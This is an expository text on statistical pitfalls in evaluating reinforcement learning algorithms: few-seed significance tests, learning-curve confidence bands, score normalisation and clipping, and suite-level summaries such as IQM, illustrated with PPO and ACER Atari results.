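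That can't be literally true, because all ten runs came from the same algorithm with the same settings, so any significant difference between the groups is a false positive. The reported t-value and p-value also can't both come from a single test. With five runs in each group, a t of 9.09 would give p = 0.00002 in an ordinary t-test, and at most 0.0008 in Welch's version. The published figures are probably averages over tests at many points along the curves.

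Those tests all use the same ten runs. A run that is ahead at one point is usually still ahead at the next, so the points are correlated. If m points on a run's curve have an average correlation of ρ with one another, their mean varies as much as the mean of this many independent points:

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If 100 points have an average correlation of 0.5, they estimate the mean about as precisely as two independent points would. Testing more points doesn't increase the number of independent runs, which is still ten. A permutation test on those ten runs can't give a p-value below 0.008, so p = 0.0016 overstates what they can show without an assumption about how the scores are distributed.

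The average t-value of 9 is also surprisingly large. Splitting ten typical normally distributed scores into the best five and the worst five would give a t-value of only about 4.2. The larger value could mean that the runs formed two tight clusters, that a few points with huge t-values dominated the average, or that the calculation counted points on the curve as extra data. Ten runs can be split into two groups of five in 126 ways, and Henderson and colleagues do not explain how they chose theirs.

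The experiment shows that the average curves of two groups of five runs can separate by chance even when the algorithm is the same, but not how often this would happen.

A gap of this kind can last for most of training, because runs that fail early often never recover. In the simplified pendulum task from earlier, 30% of runs score 0 and the rest reach 800. Two groups of five such runs will differ by at least two failures about 30% of the time. When they do, their average curves will stay at least 320 points apart from when the successful runs learn the task until training ends. The gap comes from a few failures that happened once, so its persistence doesn't confirm a real difference between algorithms.

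Repeated evaluation episodes cause the same problem as repeated points on a curve. *Maximum diffusion reinforcement learning* (2023) trains ten policies per algorithm, tests each for 100 episodes, and applies Welch's test to 1,000 returns per algorithm as if they were independent. If only 10% of the variance in those returns came from differences between policies, the standard error would be too small by a factor of 3.3. Two equally good algorithms would then appear significantly different about 55% of the time, instead of 5%. The paper correctly uses ten values per algorithm for its experiments in which the agent learns in a single continuous attempt.

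### DDPG against itself

Colas and colleagues present their example as a comparison between two well-known algorithms, Algo1 and Algo2, on HalfCheetah. They trained each five times and plotted average curves with 95% confidence intervals. Algo1 finished higher, and the intervals overlapped only a little.

Each run's score was the average of the last ten points on its learning curve, which cover 100 evaluation episodes. Welch's test gave p = 0.031, and the bootstrap interval for the difference in means was 259 to 1,564 points, which excludes zero. By the usual standards, both tests showed that Algo1 was better.

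Algo1 and Algo2 were the same program, the DDPG implementation from OpenAI's Baselines library. The bootstrap interval for the difference between their scores was centred on about 910 points. DDPG with action noise averaged between 3,500 and 3,700 in the other experiment, so a paper could have reported an improvement of roughly a quarter by giving one algorithm two names.

This is a cleaner demonstration than the TRPO split because the test used one score per run, and the runs were independent. The result was a false positive, which a test at the 5% level will sometimes produce. A single example can't show how common such errors are. In the 42-run experiment from the previous section, the false-positive rate for Welch's test was slightly above 5%, and Colas and colleagues suggest that the excess may come from the distribution of scores, which seemed to have two peaks.

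### Bands and tests along the whole curve

Most published confidence bands are pointwise, meaning that the 95% confidence level applies to each point separately. The chance that the band contains the entire true curve is lower, because each additional point is another chance to miss. With eight independent points, the chance of covering all of them would be 0.95⁸, or about 66%.

Correlation between the points changes this figure, though not always by much. *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026), a paper on experiments that switch a treatment on and off over time, calculates the coverage for several common patterns of correlation. For curves of eight points, pointwise 95% bands covered the whole curve 63% to 68% of the time. Widening the band from 1.96 standard errors to about 2.75 restored 95% coverage. Points on a learning curve may be more strongly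 correlated than these, which would raise coverage, but there are usually many more of them, which would lower it.

With few runs, a band for the whole curve is much wider than a pointwise band. With five runs and eight points, a Bonferroni correction would widen the 95% band from 1.24s to 2.35s, and with 100 points to 4.6s. That is wider than necessary, because the correction doesn't account for the correlation between neighbouring points.

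A bootstrap can preserve that correlation if it resamples whole runs rather than individual points. *Prognosis-equivalent mapping of clinical measurements via survival analysis* (2026) does this with whole patients, recalculating the curve for each resample and picking the narrowest percentile band that contains at least 95% of the resampled curves along their whole length. A researcher could do the same with training runs, but five are too few. They can be resampled in only 126 distinct ways, and no resampled average can be higher than the best run or lower than the worst.

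A researcher comparing two algorithms along their learning curves has to decide which points to test. Testing only the final point ignores how fast the algorithms learned, and choosing a point after seeing the curves lets the researcher pick a favourable one. Testing every point makes at least one false positive more likely. Colas and colleagues' rule from the previous section requires a significant difference at more than half of the points. It controls the error rate however strongly the points are correlated, provided the researcher chooses the rule in advance and the test at each point is valid.

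*Identifying Critical States by the Action-Based Variance of Expected Return* (2020) models the whole curve instead of running separate tests. It treats the average return as a random walk, in which each value starts from the previous one, and models the difference between two algorithms in the same way. It reports a difference when the 95% credible interval for the average gap lies above zero. This accounts for the smoothness of the average curve, but the model as written treats the scatter of returns around that curve as independent at each step. A run that stays lucky throughout training would therefore count as many independent lucky results, so the interval is probably too narrow when there are only a few runs.

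### Crossing curves and where training stops

When one algorithm learns faster but the other finishes higher, their curves cross, and the winner depends on where the plot ends. Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing the length of training to suit the question instead of copying it from earlier papers. If the curves are still rising at the end, the experiment has measured early learning. A claim about final performance requires training until the curves have been flat for some time. Patterson and colleagues add that the 100,000-step Atari benchmark may favour agents that learn aggressively.

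With few runs, it is also hard to tell where the curves cross. Near the crossing point, a rough estimate of the uncertainty is

standard error of the crossing point ≈ standard error of the gap / difference in slopes

If two algorithms each have five runs with a standard deviation of 800 points, the gap between their mean returns has a standard error of about 506 points. If the slower algorithm is catching up by 500 points per million steps, the crossing point has a standard error of about a million steps. Its 95% interval extends roughly 2.3 million steps either side of the estimate, which is longer than many MuJoCo experiments. Such data don't support a claim that one algorithm overtakes the other after 1.5 million steps, and they may not even be good evidence that the curves cross.

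### Average curves that no run follows

Five runs might each jump suddenly from 0 to 1,000, the first after one million steps, the second after two million, and so on up to five million. Their average would rise by 200 points every million steps, so the algorithm would appear to learn gradually. After 2.5 million steps, two runs would be at 1,000 and three at 0. Their mean would be 400, with a standard-error band from 155 to 645 that contains none of the runs.

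Tanaka and Mahmood found that neither the mean curve nor the edges of the bands in PPO's results on the pendulum task followed the path of any real run. The usual method summarises the runs separately at each time, so the plot doesn't show which values came from the same run. A point at the lower edge of the band could come from a run that never learned or from one that had briefly collapsed.

Averaging also hides instability. Patterson and colleagues trained DQN 50 times on the car task, ranked the runs by their average return, and plotted the middle run. That agent's return varied considerably more from step to step than the average curve. If every policy occasionally collapses but at different times, the average may stay almost level. Someone who plans to use one trained agent would want to know about those collapses.

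Tanaka and Mahmood considered the functional boxplot, which ranks whole curves by how close they are to the centre and shades the region covered by the central ones. It misrepresented the runs less than the usual bands did, but the edges of the shaded region can still combine pieces of different runs, and readers need to know how the ranking works. Tanaka and Mahmood prefer to draw every run and highlight a few. On a pole-balancing task, these plots revealed some failures of TD-MPC2 that were invisible in the standard-error plot, because with 100 runs the band was barely wider than the line.

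### What a few runs can and cannot establish

A few runs are enough to detect a large gap. In Tanaka and Mahmood's Atari experiments, Rainbow's average score over five games was 56% of the scale and DQN's was 22%, while the standard deviations between runs averaged 4 and 5 percentage points. The gap is about seven standard deviations, so three runs of each algorithm would almost certainly have revealed it. If five runs of one algorithm all finish above five runs of another, the permutation p-value is 0.008, which is good evidence of a difference on that task.

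A few runs can also show that an algorithm learns something, if every run rises far above its starting level and above the score of a random policy. They can expose a serious failure too, since if all five of five runs fail, the algorithm's true success rate is below 45% with 95% confidence. But five successful runs don't establish that the algorithm is reliable, because by the same calculation its failure rate could still be as high as 45%.

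Small gaps are much harder to interpret, and even the order of the curves may be wrong. If the scores follow a bell curve, this is the chance that the worse algorithm has the higher average at the end of training:

| Runs per algorithm | True gap of 0.5 standard deviations | 1 standard deviation | 2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 5 | 21% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 13% | 1% | almost 0 |

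Ranking several algorithms is riskier than comparing two because each neighbouring pair could be in the wrong order. If four algorithms are equally good, their average curves will still finish in some order, and all 24 possible orders are equally likely.

For fewer than about ten runs, Colas and colleagues recommend plotting every run as well as the mean or median. This requires no extra training, and it lets readers see whether a gap between algorithms comes from all the runs or from one failed run. Tanaka and Mahmood found such plots readable even with 100 runs.

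*RLDISCOVER* shows the value of publishing individual results, even without a curve. On a pole-balancing task, the returns of one of its evolved versions of DQN have a standard deviation of 69.0 over three seeds. Two of the runs reached the maximum return of 500, so the third must have scored about 354. The mean is therefore about 451, and a band of one standard deviation would extend to 520, which is above the maximum.

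On a spacecraft-landing task, the original DQN crashed on one of three seeds, while the evolved version landed on all three. The paper presents this as more important than the change in the mean. It may be, but if both versions were equally likely to crash, a single crash among the six runs would come from the original half the time.

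## Relative and clipped scores

Researchers rescale the scores on each task before combining them, so that tasks with large scores don't dominate the average. The rescaling determines how much each task counts, and it can change which of two algorithms has the higher average.

### The normalisation formula

Most papers use some version of this formula:

normalised score = (score − random) / (reference − random)

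Here "random" is the average return of an agent that acts at random, and the reference is a standard of good performance. Random play scores 0 and the reference scores 1, or 100%. On Breakout, the usual values are 1.7 for random play and 30.5 for a human. An agent with a return of 59.3 therefore scores (59.3 − 1.7)/(30.5 − 1.7) = 2, because it gained twice as much over random play as the human did.

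Subtracting the random score matters because scores start from different values on different tasks. *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) gives the example of one task with scores from 0 to 1 and another with scores from 1,000 to 1,001. If researchers divided one algorithm's score by another's, the difference could be huge on the first task but never more than 0.1% on the second. The formula fixes this, but it still treats every point as equally hard to earn, which is doubtful in a game like Super Mario, where the score rises as the player completes levels.

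When researchers average normalised scores over M tasks, the gap between algorithms A and B is

(1/M) × sum over tasks of (A's score − B's score) / (reference − random)

Each task's reference score therefore acts as a weight. If one task's reference is set twice as far from the random-play score, that task counts half as much, and the ranking of algorithms can change without any retraining.

### Human players and world records

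The most common references for Atari are the random and human scores from the 2015 *Nature* paper on DQN, in which the human player was a professional games tester. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) still lists them for 26 games, and *ANO* (2026), a paper on a new policy-optimisation method, uses them for its Atari results.

*ANO* also includes three games missing from the 2015 list and takes their reference scores from another paper. For Elevator Action, the reference scores are 0 for random play and 3,000 for a human. Toromanoff and colleagues measured random play on that game at 4,387, which would be 146% of human performance on *ANO*'s scale. They had removed the usual time limit, which may explain the difference, but a reference score is valid only under the rules used to measure it.

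Toromanoff and colleagues argue that the 2015 human was closer to a beginner than to an expert. On the usual scale, the human world records have a median of 4,400% and a mean of 99,300%. Their evaluation protocol, SABER, therefore uses world records as the reference for 58 games. On Video Pinball, for example, random play scores 15,721, the 2015 human 17,668 and the record holder 89,218,328. An agent that scores 500,000 points gets about 24,900% on the usual scale and 0.5% on the record scale.

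The six games from the earlier comparison of PPO and ACER show how this affects a ranking. These are the two algorithms' scores over the last 100 episodes, rescaled with the reference scores that Toromanoff and colleagues list:

| Game | ACER, human = 100% | PPO, human = 100% | ACER, record = 100% | PPO, record = 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 779% | 745% | 99% | 95% |
| Freeway | 0% | 110% | 0% | 86% |
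| Gopher | 1,828% | 125% | 10.6% | 0.7% |
| Kangaroo | 0% | 331% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Pong | 117% | 117% | 99% | 99% |
| Time Pilot | 32% | 43% | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Average | 459% | 245% | 35% | 47% |

ACER is far ahead on the human scale, but PPO is ahead on the record scale. ACER's lead comes entirely from Gopher, where the human scored only 2,412. The Gopher record is 355,040, so the game hardly matters on the record scale, and Freeway decides the result. Six games are too few to tell which algorithm is better on all 49, but here changing only the scale reverses the ranking.

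Agarwal and colleagues prefer the human scores to world records for their main Atari results because record holders played for many hours, while the agents had 30 minutes. SABER removes this time limit. Some records also coincide with limits of the game. The record on Asterix is 1,000,000, and the emulator subtracts a million points when an agent reaches that score. Toromanoff and colleagues therefore saw a nearly perfect agent's reported scores jump between 0 and a million, so a weaker agent could appear better.

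### The best result in the study

Researchers can also use the scores in their own experiment as references. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), the paper that introduced the Atari benchmark, describes a version in which the worst algorithm on each game gets 0 and the best gets 1. This keeps every score within the same range but doesn't compare the algorithms with any outside standard. On Venture, one algorithm got 1.0 although no agent came close to human performance. With only two algorithms, one always gets 0 and the other 1, so PPO's narrow lead over ACER on Time Pilot would count as much as its huge lead on Kangaroo.

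Schulman and colleagues used a related method to choose PPO's objective. They set random play to 0 and the best result on each task to 1, then averaged 21 runs (three seeds on each of seven MuJoCo tasks) for each setting. Some settings used the clipped objective. Others subtracted a penalty for KL divergence, with a strength that was either fixed or adjusted during training:

| Objective | Average normalised score |
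|---|---|
| No clipping or penalty | −0.39 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.1 | 0.76 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.2 | 0.82 |
| Clipping, ε = 0.3 | 0.70 |
| Adaptive KL penalty, three settings | 0.68 to 0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty, four settings | 0.62 to 0.72 |

PPO's score of 0.82 is relative to the best result among these 11 settings, not to the best possible performance on these tasks. The paper doesn't specify whether "best result" means the best single run or the best average for a setting. If it means the best single run, the reference on each task was the highest score from 33 runs, which partly reflects luck.

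The paper attributes the unclipped objective's average score of −0.39 to one task, HalfCheetah, where the return was very negative, so the average doesn't show that the objective was worse than random play in general. An average of −0.39 over seven tasks means a total of −2.73. If the other six tasks each scored between 0 and 1, they contributed between 0 and 6, so HalfCheetah's score must have been between −8.73 and −2.73. On that task, the unclipped objective would then have fallen below random play by roughly three to nine times as much as the best result rose above it. HalfCheetah episodes never end early, so a policy that loses points on every step keeps losing them for all 1,000 steps.

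The formula has no lower limit, so a single failure like this can outweigh the results on all the other tasks. With a floor of 0 on each task's average, HalfCheetah would count as 0 and the overall score would be between 0 and 0.86. Reaching 0.86, which is higher than PPO's 0.82, would require the unclipped objective to match the best result on all six other tasks. That is unlikely but can't be ruled out from the published average. The table is good evidence that the unclipped objective can fail badly, but it provides much less information about how well the objective works when it doesn't fail, which per-task scores would have shown.

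Using the best result as a reference also means that adding an algorithm changes everyone else's score. In this invented example, random play scores 0 on both tasks:

| Algorithm | Task 1 | Task 2 | Average without C | Average with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| B | 60 | 90 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| C | 200 | 10 | not included | 0.56 |

Without C, the best results are 100 and 90, and A leads. Adding C, which comes last overall, doubles the best result on the first task, so A's advantage there counts half as much and B takes the lead.

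The PPO table would be just as sensitive. If it had included an algorithm that rose five times as far above random play on HalfCheetah, the unclipped objective's score there would have been between −1.75 and −0.55. Its average would have risen from −0.39 to between −0.08 and 0.61, even though its runs were the same. Averages on this kind of scale can therefore be compared only within one table.

### Another algorithm as the reference

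MuJoCo has no standard human score, so papers often use another algorithm as the upper reference, which gives a baseline-relative score. *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues, 2025) uses TD3's performance as the reference on Gym's MuJoCo tasks and human performance on Atari. On the DeepMind Control Suite, it divides returns by 1,000, the maximum possible return.

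One of the paper's tables shows how much removing parts of the algorithm changes performance, and it uses the same colours for all the benchmarks. A loss of 0.5 or more counts as catastrophic. A loss of 0.5 is half of TD3's advantage over random play on Gym, half of a human's advantage over random play on Atari, and half of the maximum return on the Control Suite, so the same colour can represent very different drops in performance.

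The names of these references can also mislead. *ANO* calls TD3's score the "expert" score. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists "optimal" scores, including 10,574 for HalfCheetah. *ProDVI* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested enlarged versions of TD3 and SAC, called Deep-TD3 and Deep-SAC, on a newer version of HalfCheetah with the same physics and reward. They scored 13,528 and 14,824, or 28% and 40% above the "optimal" score. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the unmodified algorithm as its reference and states that normalised scores lie between 0 and 1, but any agent that beats the unmodified algorithm scores above 1.

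The choice of baseline can also reverse a ranking. These are some of the reference scores from Liu and colleagues:

| Task | Random | Deep-TD3 | Deep-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −0.6 | 3,908 | 5,979 |
| Walker2d | 5.1 | 4,831 | 3,640 |

Consider two hypothetical algorithms, X and Y:

| Algorithm | Ant | Walker2d | Average relative to Deep-TD3 | Average relative to Deep-SAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
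| X | 5,000 | 3,500 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Y | 4,000 | 4,500 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

For example, X's score on Ant relative to Deep-TD3 is (5,000 + 0.6)/(3,908 + 0.6) = 1.28. Its relative score on Walker2d is 0.72, and the average of the two is 1.00.

X leads by 1,000 points on Ant and Y leads by 1,000 on Walker2d, so the winner depends only on which task has the larger weight. Using Deep-TD3's scores as the reference puts X ahead, because Deep-TD3 did worse on Ant than on Walker2d and each Ant point therefore counts for more. Using Deep-SAC's scores puts Y ahead, because Deep-SAC did worse on Walker2d. The "optimal" scores from *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* are nearly the same for the two tasks, so with them X and Y would be almost level, at 1.075 and 1.077.

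The reference algorithm's score also varies by chance. Liu and colleagues used five seeds per method. If another five runs of Deep-TD3 happened to average 24% more on Ant, X would lose its lead. An interval calculated only from X's and Y's runs would not include this uncertainty.

Baseline-relative scores are especially unstable when the baseline barely learns a task, because the formula then divides by a small number. Agarwal and colleagues found this on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. Procgen papers often report scores relative to PPO because most of their algorithms build on it. These relative scores are heavy-tailed, meaning a few are far larger than the rest, so a few games strongly affect the mean.

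Suppose a new algorithm beats PPO by 10% on 15 of the 16 games. On the last game, where the maximum is 10 points above random play, PPO scores 0.5 points above random play and the new algorithm scores 5. Its PPO-relative score there is 10, which raises the average over all 16 games to 1.66. A reader could easily mistake this for a general improvement of 66%. Agarwal and colleagues recommend scaling scores by each game's estimated minimum and maximum instead. On the last game, PPO would then get 0.05 and the new algorithm 0.5. The improvement is still large, but the game can add at most one sixteenth to the average. This scale also makes it easier to include algorithms unrelated to PPO.

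### Variants of the formula

The formula gives the wrong sign when the reference algorithm scores worse than random play. On Skiing, where scores are negative, random play gets about −16,268. If the reference scored −20,000 and a new agent scored −10,000, the formula would give the new agent −1.68, even though it beat both. Toromanoff and colleagues met this problem when they rescaled Rainbow-IQN's results relative to Rainbow's, because their Rainbow agent did worse than random on Skiing. They divide by the absolute value of (reference − random), which would make the score in this example +1.68. This corrects the sign, but the size of the score depends on how far the reference fell below random play.

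*Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which introduced an improvement to DQN, avoids some of these problems by using whichever reference is higher, the human or the baseline:

improvement = (agent − baseline) / (max(human, baseline) − random)

The paper gives two reasons. First, if the baseline reaches 1% of human performance and the new agent 2%, a baseline-relative score would double even though both agents play badly, whereas the formula reports an improvement of 1 percentage point. Second, where the human score is low, human normalisation can make a tiny difference between two agents look like hundreds of percent. On Video Pinball, going from 500,000 to 502,000 points adds 103 percentage points to the human-normalised score, but the formula divides by the baseline's much larger gain and reports an improvement of only 0.4%.

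The result still depends on which algorithm is the baseline. If random play scores 0, a human 50 and two agents 100 and 400, the better agent improves on the worse one by 300%. With the roles swapped, the worse agent shows a loss of 75%. If two algorithms each win one of two games by these scores, each has an average improvement of 112.5% over the other. These percentages are fine for showing where an algorithm gained or lost, but averaging them favours whichever algorithm is not the baseline.

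Fixed references avoid this. For HumanoidBench, a set of simulated humanoid tasks, *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026) uses the success thresholds that the benchmark's designers chose for each task. They range from 700 for walking to 12,000 for reaching, so a plain average would work badly. On the Control Suite, the paper divides by the maximum return. These references still weight the tasks, but they don't change when a new algorithm appears, and researchers can't choose a convenient baseline after seeing the results.

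*Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* proposes using percentiles instead of a single reference score. A run's normalised score is the share of a reference algorithm's runs that it beats. This prevents any task from dominating and partly accounts for how hard a score is to reach. However, a run that beats every reference run gets 1 no matter how large its lead is, and estimating the percentiles well requires many reference runs.

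### Reward clipping during training

Everything so far happens after training. Reward clipping happens during training, and it changes what the agent tries to achieve. The usual version squeezes each reward into the range from −1 to 1 before the agent learns from it. (PPO's clipped objective is a separate operation.)

DQN introduced reward clipping because Atari games award points on very different scales. In many algorithms, the size of an update grows in proportion to the returns, so a learning rate that works on Pong could be far too high for a game with rewards in the thousands. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) measured update sizes in Double DQN, a variant of DQN. Typical sizes differed between games by a factor of more than a million without reward clipping and almost 10,000 with it.

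Clipping makes large and small rewards look the same to the agent. Suppose an agent has time either to collect 20 coins worth 10 points each or to find one treasure worth 1,000. The treasure gives the higher score, but after clipping the coins are worth 20 in total and the treasure is worth 1, so the agent learns to collect coins. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if every reward is larger than 1, the agent maximises how often it is rewarded instead of its total reward.

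Toromanoff and colleagues describe how clipping changes the way an agent plays Bowling. Ten strikes in a row earn a single reward of 300, which clipping reduces to 1, so the agent learns to avoid strikes and knock the pins down one at a time. In Kangaroo, their agent kept collecting easy rewards on the first level and never tried to reach the next one. They suggest that clipping may contribute, since it makes finishing a level worth no more than any other reward.

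Reward clipping works well on many Atari games. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) suggests this is because Atari designers often reward players for collecting many things, so counting rewards is a reasonable substitute for adding them up. In one of the paper's comparisons, clipping gave a significantly higher mean score than the alternatives.

Pop-Art, the method from *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, keeps the original rewards. It continually rescales the network's prediction targets to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It also adjusts the network's last layer so that the rescaling doesn't alter existing predictions. With Pop-Art, typical update sizes differed between games by a factor of less than 100. The agent's behaviour also changed. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level.

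*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) applied the idea to IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm, with one agent learning all 57 games at once. These are the median human-normalised scores:

| Agent | With reward clipping | Without reward clipping |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | about 60% | close to 0% |
| IMPALA with Pop-Art | 110% | 101% |

Reward clipping was essential for ordinary IMPALA but made little difference with Pop-Art. If a paper had compared IMPALA without clipping to another algorithm with clipping, the result would have been very weak evidence about which algorithm was better. Later agents often learn from unclipped rewards but compress large predicted values, so that a bigger reward still counts for more, as *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains.

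An agent trained on clipped rewards should still be scored on the points it earned in the game. In the coin example, its return is 200, but a program that logs the clipped rewards by mistake would report their sum, 20. The mistake would not change the reported score on Pong, where every reward is already −1 or 1.

### Capping reported scores

A capped score leaves training alone and limits how much each task can contribute to the average. *Agent57* (2020) introduced an agent designed to beat the human reference on all 57 Atari games, and reports this measure:

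capped score = max(min(human-normalised score, 1), 0)

Clipping sets any score above human performance to 1 and any score below random play to 0. *Agent57* argues that this describes general performance better, because it emphasises the games on which an agent is still worse than a human.

The six-game comparison supports that argument. If ACER doubled its normalised score on Gopher from 1,828%, its average would rise by 305 percentage points. If it learned to play Kangaroo as well as a human, its average would rise by only 17. With the cap, only the Kangaroo improvement would raise the average, still by 17 points. The cap also reverses the order on the human scale, with averages of 55% for ACER and 90% for PPO. Rescaling alone doesn't stop games with very large scores from dominating the average. *Atari-5* (2022) collected published results for many algorithms and found that scores still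 differed between games by many orders of magnitude after normalisation.

The main argument against capping scores is that it hides improvements above the cap. In Boxing, the human scored 12.1 and the maximum is 100, so agents that score 13 and 100 both get a capped score of 1. *Generalized Data Distribution Iteration* (2022) makes this objection to *Agent57*'s results. Agent57 leads on capped scores, but MuZero, an algorithm that learns a model of the game and plans with it, has higher mean and median scores without the cap. Both rankings are correct, because Agent57 reached human level on more games, including some that MuZero hardly learned, while MuZero scored much further above human level on many others.

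Caps also become less useful as agents improve. Two agents that beat the human on every game both get 100%, however much their scores differ. A higher reference, such as the world record, delays this problem.

SABER uses a cap for a different reason. Because it has no time limit, some agents play on indefinitely, and an infinite score can't go into an average. For the mean only, Toromanoff and colleagues set these games to 200% of the world record. Rainbow-IQN played three games indefinitely: Atlantis, Defender and Asteroids. Together they contribute 3 × 200/58, or 10.3 percentage points, to its mean of 30.9%. The choice of 200% is arbitrary, and the mean depends on it heavily:

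| Score given to an endless game | Rainbow-IQN's mean over 58 games |
|---|---|
| 100% of the record | 25.7% |
| 200% of the record | 30.9% |
| 1,000% of the record | 72.3% |

Asteroids alone accounts for 3.4 points of Rainbow-IQN's 6.4-point lead over Rainbow. The difference on this game is repeatable, since Rainbow-IQN played it indefinitely in all five runs and Rainbow did so in none of its five, but the cap determines how much it adds to the lead.

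Toromanoff and colleagues consider the median more relevant than the mean because outliers, especially games with superhuman scores, strongly affect the mean. SABER also sorts the games into five classes by the agent's share of the world record: failing (below 1%), poor (below 10%), medium (below 50%), fair (below 100%) and superhuman. Most games were failing or poor for both Rainbow and Rainbow-IQN, even though their means, 25% and 31%, fall in the medium class.

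*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) departs from the original rule by defining SABER as clipping scores to between 0 and 200% on every game. An agent that reached 500% of the record in a game that ends normally would keep its 500% under the original protocol but get 200% under the review's. Mean "SABER scores" from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

A floor at 0 has similar advantages and disadvantages. *Knowledge-Guided Manipulation Using Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) clips scores to between 0 and 1, then multiplies them by 1,000, so that 0 means "no better than chance". This keeps one very low score from dominating the average, as HalfCheetah's did in the PPO table. But it also gives harmless and catastrophic failures the same score, and the difference between them may be the most important result for a robot that could damage itself.

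The score also depends on whether researchers apply either limit before or after averaging the runs. If three runs have normalised scores of 0, 0 and 3, their average is 1, and a cap at 1 leaves it unchanged. Capping each run first gives 0, 0 and 1, which average 0.33. Averaging first makes the algorithm look as good as a human on that task, even though it failed in two of the three runs.

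## Summarising results over a whole suite of tasks

After rescaling, a researcher with 26 games and five runs per game still has 130 scores for each algorithm, and readers want to know which algorithm is better overall. The answer can depend on how the scores are summarised. With few runs, every summary is also uncertain, some much more than others.

### Seven ways to combine the scores

| Summary | How to compute it | What it leaves out |
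|---|---|---|
| Games won | Count the tasks on which an algorithm has the highest average | The size of each win |
| Mean | Average the task averages | Nothing, so one huge score can decide it |
| Median | Take the middle task average | The size of every score except the middle one or two |
| Interquartile mean (IQM) | Pool the runs from all tasks and average the middle half | The size of the scores in the top and bottom quarters |
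| Optimality gap | Average the shortfall below a target score, usually 1 | Any progress above the target |
| Probability of improvement | Find how often a run of one algorithm beats a run of the other on the same task, then average over tasks | The size of each win |
| Performance profile | Plot the share of runs above each score | Which task each run came from |

Agarwal and colleagues recommended the last four in 2021. With ten runs on each of 26 games, the IQM is the mean of the middle 130 of the 260 scores. The optimality gap for a target γ is the average of max(γ − score, 0) over all runs. If γ is 1, this equals 1 minus the mean of the scores capped at 1.

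To estimate the probability of improvement, a researcher compares every run of algorithm X with every run of algorithm Y on the same task, counting a tie as half a win, and then averages over tasks. Three runs of each give nine comparisons per task. If X wins six of the nine on one task and all nine on another, the average is (0.67 + 1)/2, or about 83%. An algorithm that beats the other by 1% in every comparison gets 100%, the same as one that is twice as good. If returns follow a bell curve with the same spread for both algorithms, a lead of half a standard deviation on every task gives 64%, and a lead of one standard deviation gives 76%.

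A performance profile starts near 1 at low scores and falls to 0 at high ones. The pooled median is the score at which the curve crosses one half, and if no score is negative, the area under the curve is the mean. One outlying run among 260 can shift the curve by at most 1/260 at any score. If one algorithm's curve lies above another's everywhere, a larger share of its runs exceeds any given score, but on large suites the curves usually cross.

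### PPO and ACER on eight games

The averages that Schulman and colleagues published in 2017 show how far these summaries can disagree. The eight games below were chosen to illustrate the problem, so they are not a fair sample of the benchmark. The last two columns use the standard formula, with 0 for random play and 1 for the human tester. (Boxing and Gopher differ slightly from the earlier six-game comparison because published random scores vary.)

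| Game | Random | Human | ACER, normalised | PPO, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 15.79 | 9.48 |
| Boxing | 0.1 | 12.1 | 8.23 | 7.88 |
| Enduro | 0 | 860.5 | 0.00 | 0.88 |
| Freeway | 0 | 29.6 | 0.00 | 1.10 |
| Gopher | 257.6 | 2,412.5 | 17.42 | 1.24 |
| Kangaroo | 52 | 3,035 | 0.00 | 3.31 |
| Seaquest | 68.4 | 42,054.7 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| Video Pinball | 16,256.9 | 17,667.9 | 99.20 | 14.98 |

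| Summary | ACER | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Games won | 5 | 3 |
| Mean | 17.59 | 4.86 |
| Median | 4.14 | 2.28 |
| IQM of the game averages | 6.02 | 3.38 |
| Mean capped at 1 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

ACER is ahead of PPO on the first four summaries but behind on the capped mean. ACER scored far above the human on four games and learned almost nothing on the other four, so its capped mean is close to one half. PPO beat the human on six games, came close on Enduro and failed only on Seaquest.

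ACER's median of 4.14 is the midpoint between its scores on Seaquest (0.04) and Boxing (8.23), and it didn't score close to 4.14 on any game. If ACER had also failed on Boxing, its median would have dropped to 0.02 and its IQM to 3.96.

Rescaling all 49 games in the same way gives a less one-sided picture:

| Summary | ACER | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Games won, head to head | 27 | 20 |
| Mean | 6.87 | 4.93 |
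| Median | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| IQM of the game averages | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Mean capped at 1 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

ACER wins more games and has the higher mean, the medians are almost equal, and PPO has the higher IQM and capped mean. A profile of the game averages explains the disagreement:

| Share of the 49 games with a score above | ACER | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 71% | 84% |
| 1 | 41% | 45% |
| 2 | 29% | 27% |
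| 4 | 24% | 16% |
| 10 | 12% | 4% |

PPO failed on fewer games, so a researcher who wanted an algorithm that learns something on most games would choose it. ACER had more very high scores and would be the choice for someone who cared about high scores on the games it can play. Each average comes from only three runs, and the paper's table doesn't list the individual scores, so readers can't calculate an interval for any of these summaries or an IQM over runs.

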